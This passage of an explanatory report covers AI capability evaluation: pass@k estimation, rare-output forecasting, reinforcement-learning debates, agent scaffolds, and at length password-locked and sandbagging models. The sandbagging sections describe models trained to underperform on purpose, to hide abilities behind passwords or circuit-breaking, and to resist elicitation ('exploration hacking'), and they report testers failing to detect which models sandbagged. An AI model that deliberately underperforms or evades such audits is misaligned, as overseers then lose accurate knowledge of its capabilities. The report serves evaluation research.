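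Random sampling might also contribute to these failures, since an occasional unlucky draw could ruin a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature of DeepSeek-R1 to zero and found that it did slightly worse. It collapsed at eight discs, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. This shows that unlucky draws were not the main problem, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable move can also be wrong. A temperature of zero also makes repeated attempts at the same puzzle nearly identical, so one mistake anywhere in the solution reduces the whole score to zero.

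### A million steps

If these failures come from accumulating errors, a system that catches errors should be able to go much further. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system breaks the task into small pieces and gives each one to a language model separately.

Splitting the task can help so much because a program can ask for one move at a time, collect several answers and take the majority. Without this, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With three independent answers per move, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the system completes the run about 4% of the time. With five, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the system succeeds about 99% of the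 time. These figures depend on the answers being independent. Asking again won't help if a model makes the same mistake whenever it meets a certain position.

The million-step run refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out long procedures. It doesn't refute Apple's finding about a single model writing one long answer, because the scaffold around the model did much of the work of keeping the run on course. It also doesn't test planning, because the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is known in advance.

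The failures Apple reported at eight to ten discs are real. They show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves in one answer, even when they had more than enough output space and were given the algorithm. This matters to anyone who wants a model to do a long task unsupervised. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because the experiments varied the length of the puzzles but not the training of the models, and barely varied how a model could keep track of its position. A forecaster who treated the zero scores as a limit on what AI systems could do would have missed how far a system can get when each step is slightly more reliable or is checked.

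## Repeated sampling and rare successes

Majority voting over a few samples can keep a system accurate through a million moves, but it doesn't help when correct answers are too rare to win the vote. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, a single-attempt test will nearly always record a failure. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 10,000 attempts it is over 99.99%.

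### Estimating pass@k

A tester who makes exactly k attempts at a problem and notes whether any of them worked gets a very noisy estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success. Testers therefore usually draw a larger number of answers n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose a model answers the tins problem ten times and gets 93 twice. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of these contain only wrong ones. The estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49% instead. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the formula above is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions.

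If c is zero, the formula gives zero for every k up to n and can't be used for larger k. The true success rate may still be above zero, and by the rule of three it could be about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 failures.

Testers average pass@k over a set of problems, and the average for one attempt is a poor predictor of the average for many. If a model had a 16% chance on every problem, it would solve about 97% of them within 20 attempts each. If it always solved 16% of the problems and never solved the others, more attempts would not raise that share.

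### 250 attempts at a software bug

Real models fall between these extremes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, on SWE-bench Lite, 300 reported issues from real software projects. A scaffold let the model search and edit the code, and each project's own tests checked the result. The model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

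Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On most tasks, coverage rose smoothly with k. The formula log(coverage) ≈ a·kᵇ, with a and b fitted to the data, described many but not all of the curves well. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

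These gains are only useful if someone can recognise the right answer. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama 3 8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues had to choose one answer without an answer key, by voting or with a second model that scored the solutions, their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

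Automatic checkers make mistakes too. For 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, the tests did not give consistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Even a very long run of failures can result from a grading error. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of 128 grade-school problems, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

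### Forecasting outputs too rare to sample

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how often such a model will produce outputs that never appeared in the test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, even if the sentence would appear only once in a billion samples.

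They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest score should rise along a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The invented example below uses only two measured points:

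| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast assumes that this will continue.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very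 large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries and relied on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption. The experiment is also better evidence of how often a model's refusal training fails than of whether the model has the relevant knowledge. But it shows that a test with no harmful outputs can contain enough information to predict that some will appear later.

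### Correct answers that never appear

Some knowledge hardly ever shows up in samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the missing knowledge inside the network. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity as it processes a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorized the facts in the test. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. By this measure, the probe found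 on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. They call this difference hidden knowledge.

When none of the sampled answers matched the one in the dataset, they added it to the list of candidates. In 9% of all questions, the model had never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. For example, Gemma had to name the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. (Gemma did sometimes answer "Volvo", which also counted as correct, so this question isn't one of the 9%.)

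Part of the 9% may be luck. The Volvo question had six candidate answers, so a random ranking would put the correct one first one time in six. The 1,000 answers to each question also came from a single wording, and another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. Still, the probe did better than the output probabilities for every model and every type of question, which luck can't easily explain. A thousand failures with one prompt are therefore weak evidence that a model of this size has not stored a fact.

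### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k also became the main measure in a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training behind reasoning models. This training greatly improves a model's first answers. It might teach the model to solve new problems, or it might increase the frequency of solutions that the original model rarely found.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of its reinforcement learning:

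| Stage of training | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did far better than the original with one attempt per problem, but somewhat worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding and in problems with images. On AIME24, a set of 30 difficult contest problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those and no others. They concluded that current reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond the abilities of the original. Distillation did extend the model's abilities, raising its score at every number of attempts, because a stronger model supplied the solutions it learned from.

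The results on AIME24 are weaker than they look. Every answer in that contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit about 64% of the answers at least once in the 1,024 attempts used by Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that looked guessable and found the same pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest of these and found sound reasoning from the original model for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a success only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and argues that by this measure the training does promote correct reasoning.

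Yue and colleagues' own results also show no decline in several cases. When they compared six training algorithms, the models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the original model with 256 attempts on the 821 problems, and all six did on another set of 500. The clear losses came with longer training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even as the model gains abilities. When training used only problems on which all eight sampled attempts had failed, the score with 256 attempts rose above the original model's.

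Other experiments support the same conclusion but used fewer attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model raised its score with both 1 and 32 attempts. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered its score with 32 attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one type of question, the trained model scored slightly below the original with one attempt and 4 percentage points above it with 64. The paper concludes that the trained model solved problems the original could not solve with any number of attempts, but a test with 64 attempts can't establish that.

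Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue for comparing training by its effect on a model's accessible support rather than by its type. They define accessible support as the behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget. Training that makes these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviours within reach is creation. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples can each do both.

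Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best solution to that training problem is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model finds a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. That would look like a new ability on a test with one attempt, but Li and Liu would call it elicitation. A solution with an original probability of one in a million would rise only to about 2%.

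The formula describes an ideal result. Yue and colleagues' runs did not use the penalty, and real training can only reinforce a success after the model has produced one. With eight attempts per problem, as in those runs, a one-in-a-million solution would appear about once in 125,000 passes. Li and Liu therefore expect creation to require something beyond this training, such as a search procedure, tools or solutions from a stronger model. Their boundary also depends on the number of attempts, because a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is unlikely to turn up in 64 but likely to turn up in 100,000.

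In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. Three small models learned two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so together they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After identical reinforcement learning, two still solved none, while the third, Gemma 3 1B, solved 48% with one attempt at each.

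Gemma may have learned because it already had a few successes for training to reinforce. According to the training records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. The other two models also improved once they had seen 100 examples of combined operations, which gave them some successes too. All three models had scored zero in 9,600 attempts, and these scores did not predict which of them would learn. The models are very small and the task is artificial, but the result is evidence against treating pass@k as the limit of what training can achieve.

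### One success in a million

Random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so rare successes are evidence of ability only if they are more frequent than chance would explain. One success in a million attempts at a question with a three-digit answer is far worse than blind guessing. But if each token of a 200-token program were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any particular program would have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even allowing for the huge number of programs that might work, a model that writes a working one once in a million attempts must have much of the necessary ability.

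Testers can also read the successful solutions. Brown and colleagues checked 105 of Llama 3 8B's correct answers to grade-school math problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of the answers to problems it rarely solved. Many answers in the MATH benchmark are small whole numbers, so guessing more likely explains why the score of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Changing the numbers in a problem would also expose an answer that the model had memorized or often guesses.

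A success rate of one in a million may be enough for someone who can check answers automatically. Brown and colleagues paid 0.72 cents per attempt to run DeepSeek's model on a software issue, so a million attempts would cost about $7,200. The checker would have to be extremely accurate, because if it accepted one bad answer in a thousand, it would pass about a thousand bad answers along with the single good one. Some tasks don't allow a million attempts. A failed first attempt to break into a guarded computer may alert its owners, so for such tasks the success rate on a single attempt matters far more than pass@k.

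## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

When a search for an ability fails, a tester seldom knows how good the search was, because nobody knows what the model can do. Password-locked models avoid this problem because researchers have deliberately hidden an ability in them, and the score with the password shows how much of the ability there was to find.

### Building a password-locked model

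Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. To hide a model's ability to write programs, they took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model on solutions by GPT-4, which gave them a strong model.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. It made real attempts at the problems, but poor ones.
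3. They built a training set in which problems without the password came with the weak model's answers, and problems with the password came with the strong model's answers.
4. They fine-tuned the original DeepSeek model on this set.

In symbols, the training set is

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

where x is a problem and ∪ joins the two lists. If x were the tins problem, the model might learn to answer 87 when it sees the problem alone and 93 when it sees the problem between two passwords. The password contains no help with the arithmetic, so the model must already have whatever ability the password brings out.

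The researchers then try to unlock the model, using problems that played no part in the locking, and measure the result on further new problems. A convenient measure is the share of the gap that they recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method recovered 80% of the gap. A share above 100% means the method did more than undo the lock.

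### How few demonstrations fine-tuning needed

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password, repeating the same few examples many times. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. They suggest that a long solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

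The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many examples they saw. Testers of a new model may only have demonstrations this flawed, because the new model may be stronger than any model or person available to write them. Anthropic, for instance, tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

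Training often unlocked abilities beyond those shown in the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on one task could unlock another, in some cases even when each had its own password. Training on a kind of problem that had never been locked was not very effective.

Testers without demonstrations may still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by having the locked model write 640 solutions, fine-tuning it on the best 64, and repeating the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain mistakes. It worked less well on competition mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems, so it produced few correct solutions to learn from.

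Fine-tuning may undo these locks so easily only because fine-tuning created them. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny 18-million-parameter models to apply chains of simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the task first and the lock afterwards. The number was still small, but the comparison shows that how an ability is hidden affects how hard it is to recover.

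### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on models made harder to unlock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that alters the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing.

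On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both versions, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester has the access for it.

Two later papers complicate that ranking. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) argue that steering had failed because researchers had steered in the wrong way. At any layer, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, h. They record h for some 40 pairs of runs in which the model answers honestly in one and underperforms in the other, and take the average difference as a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then replace h with

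h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h·v measures how far the activity lies along v, and t is the average of h·v in the honest runs. The formula replaces the current value along v with t. The researchers apply it at a few layers, chosen by a search.

In one small model, this value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. This would explain why earlier attempts failed, since they added a fixed amount to the activity and might not have reached the threshold. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the new method recovered 94–101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. The new method also recovered 99%, 94% and 44% on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released.

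But these experiments got their honest runs by giving the locked model its password, which a tester wouldn't have in the situation that locked models are meant to imitate. When Le, Tan and Williams-King tested a reference that didn't use the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning needs correct answers instead of honest runs, so the two methods match only if the tester has already got a few honest runs from the model. Two to five pairs of runs may be enough, and they can come from harmless questions. Readings from grade-school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden hazardous knowledge.

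The method also has limits on other tasks and locks. It recovered nearly all the hidden programming ability of three models that specialise in code, but only 39% of a general model's. On a circuit-broken model that the three researchers built themselves, it recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues, it seemed to recover 89% when a script read only the answer letter. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when the three researchers counted only coherent answers.

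Results in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, by Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), raise doubts about fine-tuning itself. They tested Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, some starting from a base model and some from a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
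|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning by about 30 points on the ordinary locked models, but fine-tuning did better by about as much on the circuit-broken base model. The last row is the paper's own method, which finds attention heads (small units within the attention mechanism) whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when the model underperforms, and trains a few parameters for each. To get honest-looking runs without the password, the researchers started the model's answer with a phrase committing it to answer correctly.

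Niyigaba and colleagues also told four unlocked models to underperform and tried to overcome the instruction. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% with five examples in the prompt and 63.6% after full fine-tuning on four demonstrations. Fine-tuning on sixteen demonstrations raised the score to 73.8%, so four were probably too few. Scores with four demonstrations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs, compared with 2 points with sixteen. A tester who fine-tuned only once on four demonstrations could have seen almost no recovery or almost complete recovery.

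On the other three models, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. With Mistral-24B, the examples lowered the MMLU score from about 24% to 16%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model is unlikely to score that far below chance on four-option questions unless it has some information about which answers are right, so the low score is a sign of hidden ability.

These experiments don't support a single ranking of the methods. Niyigaba and colleagues show that prompting can beat fine-tuning when there are few demonstrations, and Le and colleagues show that steering can match fine-tuning when honest runs are available. A tester with enough access to use all three methods has good reason to do so and report the best result.

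### Ten models and one blinded team

The researchers in these experiments knew that each model had a hidden ability. A safety evaluator does not know this, and may want to find out both whether a model is sandbagging and what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could do both. One team prepared ten models, five for a trial game and five for a final game. A second team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging, without knowing how the first team had made them.

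Each game contained two sandbagging models and three ordinary ones. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. An ordinary model had to score no more than 5 points below the model it was built from. The testers could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be honest.

In the trial game, the testers caught one of the sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and raised no false alarms. The first team then made the final models much harder to judge. The testers spent 160 person-hours on them, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, and then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

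| Model | In fact | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the testers were right about only one of the five models, Oak. They wrote that Cedar was the only one a developer should release. After training they were right about two, Cedar and Maple, but were now wrong about Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and one or none right 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the testers were worse than chance. The percentages may be too extreme, because the rules rewarded high confidence. Still, the testers had no reliable way to tell the models apart.

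The testers' expectations misled them about Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected the unknown models to be more capable than the comparison model, and became suspicious when Yew wasn't. A language-model agent that read the transcripts made a similar mistake with Baobab, treating its score of 49.9% on hard science questions as suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

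Changing the prompt was no better as a test. The testers looked for models whose scores rose by an unusual amount when the prompt changed, but ordinary models often gained as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes from text that had nothing to do with the task. Probes for signs of deception did flag Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training recovered hidden ability much better. For each task, the testers fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a Claude model. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. The testers ran out of time before they could train Oak on security exercises, the only task on which it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

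But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training can't have come from undoing the lock. A model's score with the password is therefore not always the highest it can reach. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still treats that score as the maximum for its own test model, on the grounds that the password restores the original performance almost perfectly.

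Training raised the scores of ordinary models too, which caused false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the hard science questions, and the testers took this as evidence of sandbagging. The honest comparison model gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. Most models rose to nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe, but this success was spurious because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves from the demonstration. The testers also kept the training stage that scored highest on the test, which tends to exaggerate gains.

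False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging, and a test flags all 5 along with a fifth of the other 95. Then 19 of its 24 alarms are false. Testers can ignore false alarms if they only want to know what a model can do, because training recovers the ability whether the model was sandbagging or badly prompted. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging for now. But this training would not show a developer whether the model had been underperforming deliberately, which matters for deciding how far to trust it elsewhere.

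Training on other tasks was a poor substitute for training on the tested task. Training Cedar on a demonstration from the science questions raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on many tasks. Oak underperformed on only one task, and training it on others did not improve its score there. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had brought out hidden abilities in earlier experiments, raised no scores.

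### From locked models to real ones

A locked ability may be easier to recover than one that a tester would miss in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues locked behaviour that they had just trained to a high standard, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. Undeveloped abilities can require more examples. Two of Qu's small models, for instance, needed 100 before they began to learn to combine operations. In Li and Liu's terms, a few demonstrations may be enough for elicitation but not for creation. Tests on locked models also don't show what a model could do with better tools.

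An ability may also depend on many conditions at once. A password is a single condition, and Le and colleagues could reverse its effect by changing a few values inside the network. Their method worked less well on a model they had trained with reinforcement learning to underperform in free-form answers. The suppression was spread over many tokens, and in three of four usable runs the method could not recover the ability without damaging the text. A real model might fail for a different reason on each question, perhaps because of the wording on one and the answer format on another.

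A model that withholds an ability in pursuit of a goal might also respond to training differently from one that has only learned to react to a password. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, and some kept their abilities hidden while others did not. Withholding in pursuit of a goal could also be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal that it is doing so in its written reasoning, whereas their locked models had no need to reason about it.

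Locked models are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a method can't recover an ability that the tester knows is there, its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If it can, the tester can estimate d, the probability that a test reveals an ability the model has, but only for abilities hidden in the same way. Suppose a method works on 95% of locked models but would reveal only 60% of the abilities that real models fail to show. The tester can't learn the 60% figure from locked models, and using the 95% figure instead would make them far too confident, after a failed search, that the ability was missing.

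## Tools, scaffolds and computing budgets in tests of agents

Tests on locked models do not show what a model could do with better tools or more time. Both matter greatly for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using a scaffold. When an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or a computing budget that ran out.

### One pass of the loop

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures. One builds the context, the text that the model receives. Another carries out the action the model chooses and records the result. The third determines when to stop. In symbols, one pass is

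c = C(s), a ~ π(· | c), (o, s′) ~ U(s, a)

Here s is the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. C builds the context c, and the model draws an action a according to its probabilities π. U carries out the action, which produces an observation o and a new state s′. The loop repeats until the stopping rule T ends it.

Suppose the numbers for the tins problem are in a file instead of the question. On the first pass, the model receives the question and descriptions of two tools, one for opening files and one for running code. It outputs a request to open the file, and the scaffold adds the contents to the history. On the second pass, the model writes a line of code, (48 × 36 − 519) / 13, and the scaffold runs it and records 93. On the third, the model submits 93 and the loop ends.

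The same model would fail if the scaffold rejected its request over a missing bracket, left the file's contents out of the next context or stopped after two passes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has no access to the full state and, between passes, keeps only what the scaffold puts back into the context.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

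GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the hypotheses and design, then tested five models on GAIA with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model takes turns planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing progress. In the third scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it. Each model had three attempts at 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions with each scaffold.

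The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A technical fault spoiled some of the Claude runs, so it gives two figures for Level 2:

| Model | Level 1, spoiled runs left out | Level 2, spoiled runs counted as wrong | Level 2, spoiled runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
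| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, answering 56% of Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest, but not on Level 2.

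ReAct had a web browser instead of web search and no text editor, so the 28-point gap is not purely an effect of the loop. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Opus did almost equally well with both. Starace's statistical analysis of both levels, which excludes the spoiled runs, implies that Opus's odds of a correct answer were about 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with these scaffolds as with ReAct. Better tools could therefore explain much of the gap. The loop did matter for Haiku, whose Level 1 score fell to 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater and the same tools.

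The spoiled runs also make the size of the gap uncertain. Most of them used the two planning scaffolds, and they failed when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library could not read. Counting these runs as wrong answers penalizes those scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause. Leaving them out could exaggerate the gap, since the errors arose while models were fetching web pages, and questions that require fetching pages may be harder than average. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to limit costs, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning stage may replace some of that reasoning, so the gap could be smaller with reasoning switched on.

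### A model that lost its notes

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number that people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

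| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter version with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the Standard version with maximum effort. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, lost its private reasoning after every action under the official harness, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest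 in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference in its own runs with Astra.

The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's success. With both settings on, Sol scored far below Astra, although on a different set of games. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

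ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A claim that a model cannot do something needs the second kind of test. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, but someone who saw only the Standard score might have concluded that it could not play these games as efficiently as people.

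### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

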